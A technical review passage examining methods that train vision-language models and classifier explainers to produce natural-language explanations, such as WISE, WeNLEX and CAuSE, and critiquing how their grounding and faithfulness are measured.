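For CUB, the bird dataset, the concept bank is a set of 312 attributes written by people. The pet and flower datasets come without concepts, so Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a bank for each. Language models were used to write concept banks before WISE, and *Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026) traces the practice to three methods that appeared at about the same time, Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and LaBo. Typically, a language model lists features for each class name, a selection step keeps the most representative ones, and CLIP scores every image for every feature. This removes the cost of annotation, but the phrases can be hard to check. For example, one concept in the pet bank describes a short, smooth, mostly white coat, and a dog with a long white coat matches only part of it.

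CLIP first gives each photograph a score $s(x, c_m)$ for each of the $M$ concepts in the bank, using the cosine formula given earlier. A simple classifier then learns to predict the class from these scores alone:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{m} w_{y,m}\, s(x, c_m) + b_y\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(\sum_{m} w_{y',m}\, s(x, c_m) + b_{y'}\right)}$$

Each class $y$ has a constant $b_y$ and one weight $w_{y,m}$ per concept. If the weight of "crest" for the cardinal is positive, a higher crest score makes the answer "cardinal" more likely. CLIP and this classifier together form a concept bottleneck model, and class labels are enough to train it.

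WISE then marks each concept as present (1) or absent (0) in a photograph whose true class is $y$:

$$z_m(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x, c_m)\, w_{y,m} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This sign rule tests whether a concept counts in favor of the true class, not whether the photograph shows it. CLIP's cosine scores for photographs and short phrases are usually above zero, in which case the sign of the product of score and weight depends only on the weight. Every cardinal then gets the same marks, even one whose crest is behind a leaf. Centering the scores around zero would cause a different error. A cardinal would have a negative score and a negative weight for "black wings", so their product would be positive and the rule would mark black wings as present. Jiang and colleagues discuss neither problem.

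The next step can restore some differences between photographs of the same class. A logistic regression, trained with the marks as labels, turns the CLIP scores into a probability $P_m(x)$ that concept $m$ is present. For each concept, WISE picks the probability threshold with the best macro F1 score, an average that gives "present" and "absent" equal weight. WISE then marks any concept below its threshold as absent, even if the original mark was right. This is meant to keep only visually salient concepts, so that the VLM doesn't have to learn to mention details that are barely visible.

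When a dataset already has human concept labels, WISE uses those and skips the sign rule. All eight datasets on which Jiang and colleagues measured explanation quality had such labels. Their main results therefore come from human concept labels as well as class labels, although they present WISE as working for any dataset with class labels.

### Choosing a few concepts with decision trees

An explanation that covered all 312 bird attributes would be unreadable. To shorten it, WISE first finds the concepts that are typical of each class by averaging their probabilities over the training photographs $D_y$ of that class:

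$$P(c_m \mid y) = \frac{1}{|D_y|} \sum_{x \in D_y} P_m(x)$$

Concepts with an average above 0.5 become candidates for the class's *Prior Tree*. This is a decision tree, which splits the photographs by one yes-or-no question at a time, and its goal is to separate the class from all others in as few questions as possible. At each step, it picks the concept that leaves the resulting groups least mixed. The measure of mixing is *Gini impurity*:

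$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of photographs in a group that are of kind $k$. There are only two kinds here, the target class and everything else, so $G$ is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix.

Suppose the training set has 4 northern cardinals, 4 scarlet tanagers and 4 blue jays, and the cardinal is the target. At the start, a third of the photographs show the target:

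$$G = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = 0.444$$

The concept "red feathers" puts the 4 cardinals and 4 tanagers in one group and the 4 jays in another. The first group is an even mix and the second is pure. Weighting each by its size gives

$$G = \tfrac{8}{12} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{4}{12} \times 0 = 0.333$$

Among the 8 red birds, "crest" then separates the cardinals from the tanagers, and the impurity falls to 0. The cardinal's path through the tree is "red feathers, crest". (Starting with "crest" would also have given 0.333, since it groups the cardinals with the jays, so the order of these two is arbitrary.)

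The Prior Tree describes a class, but a photograph may not show all of the class's typical features. Suppose a leaf hides the crest in one of the 4 cardinal photographs, and the probabilities for "crest" are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10. The average is 0.71, so "crest" remains typical of cardinals. But for the photograph with the leaf, WISE keeps only "red feathers" from the path. It then collects the photographs from other classes that also show red feathers, in this case the 4 tanager photographs.

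To separate the cardinal from the tanagers, WISE builds an *Affirmation Tree* from further concepts that the photograph does show. "Thick orange bill" would be enough if the concept bank included it. If the bank has only red feathers, crest, black wings and blue feathers, the photograph shows no further concepts from it, so the cardinals and tanagers stay evenly mixed, with an impurity of 0.5.

WISE then uses an *Elimination Tree*, which rules out the remaining classes with concepts that are common in them but absent from the photograph. Tanagers have black wings and this bird does not, so "no black wings" removes the tanagers and brings the impurity to 0. Noting that no crest is visible would not help, because tanagers have no crest. The explanation for this photograph becomes "red feathers, no black wings".

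If experts saw a crest but CLIP scored it below the salience threshold, the crest is marked 0, meaning absent, and an explanation could include the false claim that the bird has no crest. Jiang and colleagues write that the Elimination Tree uses true negatives, but their formula allows any concept marked 0.

The trees reveal when a concept bank is too small. If some impurity remains after both trees, the bank can't distinguish the class from its rivals, and Jiang and colleagues recommend adding concepts. They found such gaps in the bank for skin diseases, where some diseases had identical concepts. But an impurity of 0 only means that the explanation singles out the class within the dataset. "Red feathers, no black wings" would also fit a summer tanager, which is red all over. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that it makes explanations from several datasets hard to combine.

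### From concepts to sentences and training

A program inserts the concepts into fixed sentences. Each explanation lists the concepts that are present, starting with the most typical of the class, then any that are absent, and ends with the label. One example from Jiang and colleagues lists a white breast, white underparts and a hooked bill, then a back pattern that is not solid and an under tail that is not brown, and ends with the label Laysan albatross.

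Other examples cite things that no photograph shows. The explanation for a gorilla mentions a diet of leaves, the one for an ambulance mentions a high price, and the one for a plum mentions mild medicinal properties. These concepts come from the bank for LAD, a set of datasets about animals, fruits, vehicles, electronics and hairstyles. Some statements are wrong, such as the claim that a computer's power supply unit is for display. The example from the pet dataset describes a Japanese Chin as having a short, smooth coat, but the breed has long, silky hair.

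The VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, learns in two stages. It first learns to answer questions about single concepts, such as the color of a bird's feathers, and then to write whole explanations followed by the label. Training adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

*Enhancing Cognition and Explainability of Multimodal Foundation Models with Self-Synthesized Data* (2025) uses a related method without decision trees. Training starts with synthetic answers that mention expert-defined concepts, chosen for how well they match the image. After each round, a filter selects the best answers for the next round.

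### Results

Jiang and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2-VL-7B. One learned from WISE explanations, one learned from labels alone, and one had no extra training but received a prompt to think step by step, together with a range of concepts to consider. None of them had a list of classes to choose from. The main measure of the explanations was concept precision:

$$\text{concept precision} = \frac{\text{stated concepts that match the expert label}}{\text{all stated concepts}}$$

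If an explanation says a bird has red feathers, a crest and no black wings, and the experts agree with everything but the crest, its concept precision is 2/3. Jiang and colleagues call this measure "interpretability".

The table shows accuracy and concept precision in percent. The decision tree is one of the small models Jiang and colleagues tested for comparison, and it uses CLIP's concept labels. SkinCon is a collection of skin disease photographs, which they sorted into 3 or 9 classes.

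| Dataset | Accuracy, trained on labels | Accuracy, WISE | Precision, untrained VLM | Precision, decision tree | Precision, WISE | Concepts per explanation, WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 82.40 | 83.69 | 55.20 | 87.79 | 65.03 | 7 |
| SkinCon, 3 classes | 74.61 | 74.61 | 24.33 | 79.92 | 87.40 | 17 |
| SkinCon, 9 classes | 60.37 | 62.23 | 28.76 | 91.67 | 93.45 | 23 |
| LAD animals | 97.50 | 97.62 | 55.90 | 82.89 | 82.78 | 3 |
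| LAD electronics | 94.55 | 94.70 | 69.44 | 82.12 | 98.74 | 3 |
| LAD hairstyles | 59.02 | 61.61 | 23.28 | 60.38 | 83.44 | 4 |
| LAD fruits | 93.47 | 93.17 | 74.41 | 76.77 | 96.67 | 5 |
| LAD vehicles | 94.10 | 93.88 | 74.70 | 75.61 | 95.12 | 3 |
| Mean | 82.00 | 82.69 | 50.75 | 79.64 | 87.83 | 8 |

Concept precision rose by 37 percentage points, from 50.75% for the untrained VLM to 87.83% for the one trained with WISE. Jiang and colleagues incorrectly report this as a 37% improvement. The trained VLM scored 8 points higher than the decision tree on average, but on birds it scored 65.03% and the tree scored 87.79%. About one in three of the VLM's statements about birds therefore disagreed with the experts.

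The VLM's win over the decision tree is weaker evidence of weak-to-strong generalization than it seems, because the VLM learned from correct class labels and from human concept labels, which CLIP only filtered. In the usual weak-to-strong setup, the strong model learns only from the weak model's flawed labels.

Mean accuracy was 0.69 points higher when the VLM wrote an explanation first than when it was trained on labels alone, with gains on five datasets, no change on one and small losses on two. Some of the gains come from very few images. The SkinCon percentages are all consistent with a test set of 323 photographs. If that is its size, the gain of 1.86 points on 9 classes amounts to six photographs. The VLM trained on labels alone was also not trained on the questions about single concepts, so these may account for some of the gain.

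Accuracy hardly changed on the two datasets without concept labels, going from 94.19% to 93.87% on Oxford-Pets and from 98.72% to 98.88% on Oxford-Flowers. These are the only datasets where WISE had to rely on its sign rule. Jiang and colleagues could not measure concept precision there because they had no expert labels, and they base their claim of better explanations on examples.

On the other datasets, Jiang and colleagues scored the CLIP-based concept bottleneck model by whether the sign of each concept's contribution matched the expert label. The average was 55.62%, barely better than guessing between present and absent, which gives a rough idea of how accurate the sign rule is. The rule might do better in WISE, which applies it to the true class instead of the predicted one and uses a threshold to remove doubtful concepts. Still, someone who has only class labels should not expect 87.83%.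 A sensible precaution is to have an expert check a few hundred of the generated statements before training on them.

### Which parts of the method matter

Jiang and colleagues also trained the VLM on simpler explanations of the CUB photographs. The table shows the concept precision (in percent) of the explanations it then generated, for all concepts and separately for those it described as present and those it described as absent.

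| Training explanations | All | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 65.03 | 62.34 | 69.92 |
| WISE without the salience threshold | 32.73 | 32.65 | 48.39 |
| WISE with concepts in random order | 61.46 | 56.22 | 69.13 |
| All visible concepts, in a fixed order | 49.68 | 49.68 | – |
| Trees for single photographs only | 56.13 | 52.91 | 65.99 |
| One tree per species | 62.21 | 56.84 | 67.74 |

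The salience threshold matters most, since precision halves without it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it keeps the model from relying on features it can't detect. It may also protect the trees from annotation errors, because a tree that can use any feature to set one photograph apart will readily split on one that an annotator marked by mistake.

Listing every visible concept, as a caption would, lowered precision to 49.68%. Selecting concepts therefore produces fewer and more accurate statements. Using a random order reduced performance by less than 4 points.

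The last row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. With one tree per species, the training explanations ignore differences between individual birds. A model that learned them perfectly would write the same text for every cardinal, whether or not the crest was visible. Yet the model trained on these explanations had a precision only 2.82 points below that of WISE.

### What concept precision can't show

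Concept precision compares an explanation's text with expert labels and does not account for how the model arrived at its own label. It therefore measures whether the explanation is grounded, not whether it is faithful. Jiang and colleagues describe the reasoning WISE produces as faithful but report no test of this.

Concept precision also has weaknesses as a measure of grounding. It counts only the concepts that an explanation mentions, so leaving out a decisive feature doesn't lower the score. An explanation can also score well by mostly listing absent features. On the 9-class version of SkinCon, precision was 75.00% for concepts that the model called present, 94.41% for those it called absent and 93.45% overall. These figures imply that about 95% of the statements were about absent features, or roughly 22 of the 23 in a typical explanation. Most of the 48 skin features are presumably missing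 from any one photograph, so calling them absent is usually right, but a doctor learns little from a long list of absent features.

The comparison with the untrained VLM is also uneven. GPT-4o scored the untrained model's free text, while a program scored the trained model's fixed sentences by pattern matching. GPT-4o may have misread some statements or matched them to the wrong concept. The trained model had also learned the experts' vocabulary and the kinds of features they tended to mark. Some of the 37 points may reflect these advantages rather than better perception. To find out how much, one could have GPT-4o score both models and have people check a sample.

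Annotation errors affect the result for birds. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels of individual CUB photographs with the typical attributes of each species. For 17 attributes, annotators had marked a typical attribute as present in only 57.50% of the photographs. Sometimes the feature was out of view, but often the label was probably wrong. A VLM can therefore lose points for correctly mentioning a bird's white breast because an annotator failed to mark it.

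### Seeing the features or reciting them

A model trained with WISE could produce the explanation "red feathers, crest" and the label "northern cardinal" in two ways. It could find the red feathers and crest in the photograph and conclude from them that the bird is a cardinal. Or it could first recognize the cardinal, from any features, and then list what cardinals usually look like. The explanation can come first in the text either way, because a model can recognize the bird before it writes anything.

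The training data doesn't favor the first way. WISE starts from the true label and searches for concepts that support it, so every training explanation justifies an answer that was already known. The same is true of the GPT-4o explanations that lowered accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. To imitate these explanations, the VLM has to produce the right concepts for a cardinal without being given the label. It can do this efficiently by recognizing the species and recalling its features.

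Some of the results suggest that recitation occurs. A VLM can't see that a gorilla eats leaves, for example. If it writes this before naming the animal, it must have already identified or guessed the species and inferred the diet from that, rather than using the diet to identify the species.

The bird results are also consistent with this. A model that listed typical attributes would match the annotators about 57.50% of the time on the 17 attributes that Bader and colleagues compared. The VLM's precision for concepts it marked as present was 56.84% with one tree per species and 62.34% with WISE. The sets of attributes differ, so the comparison is rough. WISE's additional 5.50 points could come from looking at the individual bird or from choosing concepts that annotators mark more reliably.

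Bader and colleagues found more direct evidence of this behavior in other models. They used an image generator to produce 38,400 pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak. On ordinary CUB photographs, a standard concept bottleneck model got 95.9% of the relevant attributes right. On the changed pictures, it detected the new attribute only 40.8% of the time and still reported the old one 48.4% of the time. They conclude that such models infer concepts from the class they predict.

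CLIP made similar errors. The version that WISE uses for most datasets picked the new attribute in 45.5% of the pictures and the old one in 26.8%, where chance was 9.3%. People picked the new one in 92.4%. CLIP's scores thus lean toward a species' usual features even before WISE applies its class averages. None of the models in this experiment writes text, so the results don't establish that a VLM trained with WISE would behave the same way.

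Studies differ on whether VLMs' errors come more from language or from the visual signal. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) cites a finding by Han and colleagues that expectations from language often mislead models on perceptual tasks. In *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026), researchers asked VLMs whether objects had attributes that they lacked. The visual signal explained the false "yes" answers better than the model's expectation without an image did, although that expectation helped predict which colors models would wrongly confirm. This result is evidence against the idea that models ignore the picture, but it doesn't rule out recitation, because a model could use the picture to recognize a cardinal and then recite the features of cardinals.

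Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues noticed in preliminary experiments that a VLM could name a flower correctly while giving the wrong number of petals. The model evidently did not need the petal count in its explanation to identify the species.

### Making the label depend on the explanation

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a VLM trained with WISE can still use the photograph when it writes the label. Jiang and colleagues hope that short explanations will let experts in settings such as clinics correct a model quickly by changing a wrong concept. Such a correction only helps if the label depends on the explanation, and they did not test whether it does.

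Yamaguchi and Nishida try to make the label depend on the explanation by hiding the image. In their method, which needs no training, a VLM first writes a list of relations, such as "bird – has – crest", and rates the importance of each from 0 to 1. It then predicts the label once from each relation $r_k$ and the question $q$, without the image, and combines the predictions:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid r_1, \dots, r_K, q) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid r_k, q)^{\bar{s}_k}, \qquad \bar{s}_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

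Here $s_k$ is the rating of relation $k$. Multiplying the predictions favors labels that fit all of the relations. For example, a cardinal fits both "red feathers" and "crest", while a tanager fits only the first and a jay only the second. The ratings have a limited effect, since a relation rated 0 still gets more than a third of the weight of one rated 1.

With the image hidden, the label has to come from the relations and the model's general knowledge. But the relations may still come from recognizing the species, and can even name it. One example from Yamaguchi and Nishida is a cat standing on a mossy branch, which already includes the answer if the task is to name the animal. A developer using this method for classification should forbid class names in the relations and still check whether the remaining features come from the photograph.

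### Experiments that would separate the two readings

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of whether explanations from a WISE-trained model are faithful. *NeRD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with WISE, uses rules to produce chains of thought for diagnosis from medical images. The experiments below are proposals that follow from the arguments above.

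The easiest test needs no new training. Researchers could score the existing explanations only on photographs of birds that look atypical for their species, such as cardinals with a hidden crest. The VLM will mention the crest anyway if it is reciting the species' typical features instead of describing the photograph. Because of the errors in CUB, researchers would first have to confirm that the crest is hidden. For comparison, a program could list the most typical features of the species that the VLM named. If this list matches the expert labels as often as the VLM's own explanation does, concept precision provides no evidence that the VLM looked at the features.

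Pictures with a changed attribute, like those by Bader and colleagues, would give a clearer answer, especially when combined with the single-concept questions from the first stage of training. For a picture of a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak, the VLM could first answer a question about the beak's shape and then, in a separate conversation, write a full explanation. If it answers "needle-shaped" but writes "cone-shaped" in the explanation, it can perceive the beak but is repeating the typical description of a cardinal. If it gets both wrong, it may not perceive the change. If it gets both right, the explanation reflects the picture, at least for this feature.

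Even then, the label might not depend on the beak. A model could describe each bird in detail and still label it based on the background. To test this, researchers would have to swap a concept in the explanation or change only the background, then see whether the label changes.

Another experiment would test whether the trees make the labels more accurate. One copy of the VLM would train on the single-concept questions and then on labels alone, and another would train on the same questions and then on WISE explanations. If both reached the same accuracy, the 0.69-point gain would come from learning to recognize concepts, and the written explanations could be left out when only the label matters.

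## Training explanations against the classifier's own features and predictions

WISE builds its explanations from true labels, while other methods start from an existing classifier. They train or steer a text generator, called the writer here, so that what the classifier computed can be recovered from the text. For example, if the classifier recognizes cardinals by the snow around them, the explanation should mention snow.

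This approach can also produce explanations of a classifier's mistakes. Its training signals are the classifier's internal features and predictions, which are available for every image, including misclassified ones. Nobody writes reference explanations for one classifier's mistakes, such as calling a cardinal a tanager, and another classifier will make different mistakes.

### Rebuilding an X-ray from its explanation

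*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) applies this idea to chest X-rays. The classifier, a convolutional network, marks each of ten findings as positive, uncertain or negative. Some findings are diagnoses, such as pneumonia, and others are evidence, such as lung opacity. WeNLEX generates one explanation for each diagnosis marked positive or uncertain. It takes the classifier's image features, all of the classifier's predictions and the name of the diagnosis, and produces an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents a sentence. A decoder then turns the embedding into words.

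Three losses train the writer. The *plausibility loss* makes its explanations resemble those of clinicians. It uses a bank of five clinician explanations for each of seven diagnoses, or 35 sentences in total. These sentences don't belong to particular training images, so the loss compares the generated embeddings $\hat{e}$ with the clinicians' embeddings $e$ as two groups:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg}\, k(\hat{e}, \hat{e}') + \operatorname{avg}\, k(e, e') - 2 \operatorname{avg}\, k(\hat{e}, e)$$

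The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. The result, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is near 0 when the two groups have the same distribution.

The *reconstruction loss* tests how much of the X-ray survives in the explanations. A small network $G$ turns each embedding into a grayscale image, and the classifier computes features $F$ for it. If the classifier found $K$ diagnoses in the X-ray $x$, the loss compares the features of $x$ with the average over the $K$ generated images:

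$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \left\lVert F(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F(G(\hat{e}_k)) \right\rVert_2$$

It uses an average because the features of the original X-ray describe all of its findings together.

The *classification loss* pushes the classifier's prediction on each generated image to match its original prediction for that diagnosis. If the classifier predicts pneumonia for a healthy lung, it should also predict pneumonia for the image generated from the explanation. Using the true label as the target would train the writer to explain a prediction the classifier never made.

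None of these losses requires the generated image to look like an X-ray. The network $G$ is trained together with the writer, so it may produce patterns that trigger the right features but mean nothing to a doctor.

The system also used medical text beyond the 35 sentences. The writer's encoder and decoder were trained on other collections of radiology reports, and a program extracted the classifier's training labels from reports.

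### A frozen classifier or a jointly trained one

Rio-Torto and colleagues trained WeNLEX either with a frozen, already trained classifier or by training the classifier and the writer together. In joint training, a copy of the classifier, updated every 1,000 steps, computed the reconstruction and classification losses. The classifier itself could therefore reduce these losses only by passing more useful features and predictions to the writer.

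The table compares both versions with a fully supervised writer, which was trained jointly with its classifier and on an explanation for every training image. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks images, where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking. The sections below explain the other measures.

| Measure | Fully supervised | WeNLEX, frozen classifier | WeNLEX, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
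| Classifier's AUC | 64.08 | 65.13 | 67.34 |
| Clinical-evidence score | 10.37 | 9.40 | 10.61 |
| Predictions changed by deletion (%) | 97.63 | 91.48 | 95.65 |
| Average shift in the diagnosis score | 0.565 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Reader accuracy, explanation only (%) | 89.97 | 90.46 | 91.21 |
| Reader accuracy, image only (%) | 83.29 | 82.47 | 79.91 |
| Reader accuracy, both (%) | 88.26 | 88.82 | 86.91 |

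Joint training raised the AUC by 2.21 points, and Rio-Torto and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the fully supervised system, which also used joint training, had the lowest AUC of the three, so joint training alone doesn't explain the gain. They also don't report how much AUC varies between runs. Joint training produces a new classifier, so a hospital that wants to understand the one it already uses needs the frozen version.

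To compute the clinical-evidence score, a program lists the evidence each explanation mentions and compares it with the evidence the classifier predicted. The score is a macro F1, and all three systems reach only about 10%. The jointly trained version scores 0.24 points higher than the supervised one. When Rio-Torto and colleagues repeated the frozen version with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 1.16 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

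A high evidence score would also be weak support for faithfulness. The classifier predicts "opacity" and "pneumonia" side by side, and the writer receives both predictions as input. An explanation that cites an opacity as a sign of pneumonia may only be repeating these two outputs, even if whatever made the classifier predict an opacity did not affect its pneumonia prediction.

The reconstruction loss doesn't seem to add much detail either. The main version compares 401,408 feature values from an early layer of the classifier. When Rio-Torto and colleagues compared only the classifier's 30 output values, the evidence score was about the same, at 9.62, and the explanations were somewhat more alike.

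### Deletion without a control

A deletion test hides the part of the image that an explanation refers to and checks whether the prediction changes. Rio-Torto and colleagues had CheXagent, a VLM for chest X-rays, draw boxes around the regions that each explanation described. They then covered the boxes and ran the classifier again.

The fully supervised writer did best, with 97.63% of predictions changed and a much larger average shift in the diagnosis score. Yet Rio-Torto and colleagues introduced WeNLEX because they consider fully supervised explanations unfaithful. Either these explanations are more faithful than they assume, or the test measures something else. The comparison is also imperfect because the three systems in the table explain different classifiers.

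Comparisons on the same frozen classifier suggest that the deletion test isn't very sensitive to the content of the explanations. Deletion changed 91.95% of predictions with only the plausibility loss, and 91.48% after adding both losses meant to enforce faithfulness. A version with a different plausibility loss produced very similar sentences for each diagnosis and had the worst evidence score, 4.88, but deletion changed 94.72% of its predictions.

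Rio-Torto and colleagues don't report a control in which boxes of the same size cover random places. Covering any large part of an X-ray may change the prediction, especially when the classifier is this weak. If random boxes also changed about 90% of predictions, the results would provide almost no evidence about the explanations. Another useful control would cover the regions that CheXagent finds for a different patient's explanation, to test whether the specific text matters.

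### How well a reader can predict the classifier

*Simulatability* means how well a reader can predict a model's output from its explanation. Rio-Torto and colleagues used CheXagent as the reader and asked it whether a given diagnosis was present. For the frozen classifier, CheXagent matched the prediction 82.47% of the time from the X-ray alone and 88.82% with the explanation as well, a gain of 6.35 percentage points. The gain was 7.00 points with joint training and 4.97 with full supervision.

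The reader did even better with the explanation alone, at 90.46%, which suggests that it mostly took the answer from the text. An explanation that mentions "signs of edema" reveals that the classifier predicted edema, even if the rest of the sentence is wrong. WeNLEX also generates explanations only for diagnoses that the classifier labels present or possible, so the right answer seems always to be "yes". Rio-Torto and colleagues cite earlier work on adjusting simulatability for such leakage but report no adjustment.

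The score also depends on the reader. The WeNLEX paper also tests a version trained with a bank of sentences that GPT-4o had rewritten for people without medical training. The classifier was the same, but CheXagent's accuracy from the explanation alone fell to 64.35%. The paper suggests that CheXagent no longer recognized the diagnoses in everyday language. Deletion still changed 91.43% of predictions.

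A better test would prevent the reader from copying the label. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes one for single features inside a vision model. The reader, GPT-5.6-Terra, receives an explanation of a feature and two images, and must pick the one that activates the feature more strongly. For a bird classifier, researchers could show the reader two photographs that both got the label "northern cardinal" and ask which got the higher cardinal score. Since the label is the same for both, the reader would have to use other information in the explanation, such as the classifier's reliance on snow.

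Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use another control in their work on language models. They compare the probability that a reader gives the correct answer $y$ when it has the matching explanation $z$ and when it has an explanation $z'$ of a similar text with a different answer:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y \mid z')}$$

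For example, one text might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that only mentions the lending of a book scores 0, because it doesn't help the reader work out who lent it. For birds, $z'$ could explain a similar photograph that the classifier labeled "scarlet tanager". Both explanations would have to leave out the species names.

An explanation can be unfaithful even if a reader can use it to predict every label correctly. For example, "red feathers and a crest" is enough to identify a cardinal, even if the classifier relied on the snow in the image.

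### Information that the words leave out

WeNLEX's losses apply to the embedding, and the decoder produces words only after training. The embedding could therefore carry information that the sentence lacks. For example, two embeddings could both decode to "opacity at the left lung base suggests pneumonia" but differ in small ways that let $G$ draw a larger heart in one image than in the other. The reconstruction loss would reward this difference, but a doctor reading the sentence would never see it.

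The decoder's success in reproducing ordinary radiology sentences doesn't rule out the problem, because the writer's embeddings don't come from encoding a sentence. A simple test would decode each embedding into words, encode those words and pass the new embedding to $G$. If $G$ recovered the classifier's features and prediction about as well as before, the information would be in the words. Rio-Torto and colleagues don't report such a test.

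Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) leave a similar gap in *CAuSE* because they did not test their method on plain image classification. CAuSE explains classifiers that take an image and a text together, and they tested it on memes, questions about pictures and e-SNLI-VE. But the method needs only an encoder followed by one or two classification layers (the "head"), which image classifiers also have.

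CAuSE keeps the classifier frozen and feeds its internal representation to GPT-2, a small language model, as the first input. GPT-2 learns from human explanations, or from GPT-4o's explanations for the memes, so CAuSE needs much more supervision than WeNLEX. A second head, built like the classifier's own, takes GPT-2's output and must predict the same label as the classifier.

The two heads are also trained to give the same output as each other under *interchange interventions*. Each intervention saves the values of a random 20% of the heads' neurons on one input, then runs the heads on another input with the saved values in place of the new ones. This is meant to make the second head compute the label the same way as the first.

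However, the second head's input is the writer's scores for all the words in its vocabulary, added up over the sentence, rather than the explanation itself. A person sees only the chosen word at each position, so the scores of the other words can carry information that the person never sees. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also prove that the explainer mirrors the classifier, but the key step of the proof covers only an idealized case with two neurons and also concerns the scores.

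In their main test, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues changed the classifier's internal representation until its label changed, then checked whether the explainer's label changed to match. Their final score combines this agreement with the share of usable outputs. CAuSE beat both of its simpler versions in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. For one classifier on the memes, CAuSE scored 52.7, compared with 18.2 for an explainer that only imitated explanations. CAuSE had lower agreement there (55.4% compared with 83.0%), but scored higher because 50.1% of its outputs were usable, compared with 10.2%.

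This test checks the label but not the reason. For one antisemitic meme, the explanation CAuSE generated matched the classifier's label, "offensive," but wrongly said that the meme promoted stereotypes about Muslims. In another case, the classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on, and CAuSE generated the explanation that the picture was black and white. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have used a shortcut. They could have tested this by coloring the picture, but they report no such test.

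A judge model compared the reasons with estimates of which words and image regions had influenced the classifier. On a scale from 0 to 2, CAuSE averaged between 1.01 and 1.15 on the three datasets, and its simpler versions averaged between 0.67 and 0.98.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic had one model describe a language model's internal activations in words, and a third model rebuild the activations from those words alone.

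The descriptions must then carry the information needed for reconstruction, but they can still be false. Lek and colleagues tested four released systems of this kind. Using only the descriptions, a reader picked the true continuation of the original text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. Yet between 76.3% and 92.6% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by that text. When Lek and colleagues trained such systems themselves, the share of these claims grew as reconstruction improved. Rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations instead reduced this share, for example from 77.8% to 60.8% on Gemma-3-12B.

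The same could happen with image classifiers. If a writer mentioned "black wings" whenever there was snow, the rebuilding network could learn that "black wings" means snow. The reconstruction would be accurate, but the explanation would mislead readers.

### Scoring the words themselves

Two other methods score actual words against the classifier and need no example explanations. Both use the usual final step of an image classifier, which compares the image's feature vector $f$ with one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score, $w_c \cdot f$.

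Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, train a small network $m$ to turn "an image of a cardinal" into the classifier's weight vector for cardinals, and likewise for every other class. With $t_c$ for the embedding of the phrase for class $c$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c} \left(1 - \cos(m(t_c), w_c)\right)$$

Training takes about ten seconds and uses no images. The network can then map other text into the same space as the image features. To explain a prediction, a program adjusts extra inputs to GPT-2, whose parameters stay frozen. These inputs steer GPT-2 toward words whose vectors point in the same direction as $f$. The result is a single sentence. For a picture of a turtle in red light that the classifier labels a volcano, for example, the sentence attributes the prediction to fire, lava and a red glow. Each explanation takes about 35 seconds.

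The network $m$ produces only rough vectors for unfamiliar text. After Sammani and Deligiannis trained it on 900 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 classifier using its vectors correctly classified 33.28% of images from the other 100 classes, compared with 13.04% for an earlier method.

They compared their explanations with those of four supervised models. Theirs scored higher on CLIP's measure of how well a text fits an image (30.56 for ResNet-50, against at most 28.53 for the others). But CLIP isn't the classifier they wanted to explain, and their method uses the same CLIP score to choose its final sentence from several candidates.

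A more relevant measure uses an image generator to turn each explanation into a picture, then compares the classifier's features for this picture with those for the original. On this measure, Sammani and Deligiannis's method scored about the same as the supervised writers for three convolutional networks and worse for two transformers. For one transformer, its similarity was 0.314, compared with at least 0.354 for the supervised writers. Sammani and Deligiannis object that the measure compares only the direction of the feature vectors, but their method also uses direction to steer the text.

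The supervised writers also had identical CLIP scores for all five classifiers, which suggests that they produced the same explanations each time. If so, explanations generated independently of the classifier matched its features at least as well as those guided by the features.

A deeper problem is that $f$ describes the whole image, including features that don't affect the label. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, therefore measure how a phrase affects the class score. Their method, FaithTrace, first learns a linear map $h$ from the classifier's features to CLIP's image space. For each phrase $t$, it finds the small change in $f$ that most increases the similarity between $h(f)$ and CLIP's vector for the phrase. With $\hat{v}_t$ for this direction, scaled to length 1, and $g_c$ for the score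 of class $c$, the influence of the phrase is the directional derivative:

$$I_c(t) = \nabla g_c(f) \cdot \hat{v}_t$$

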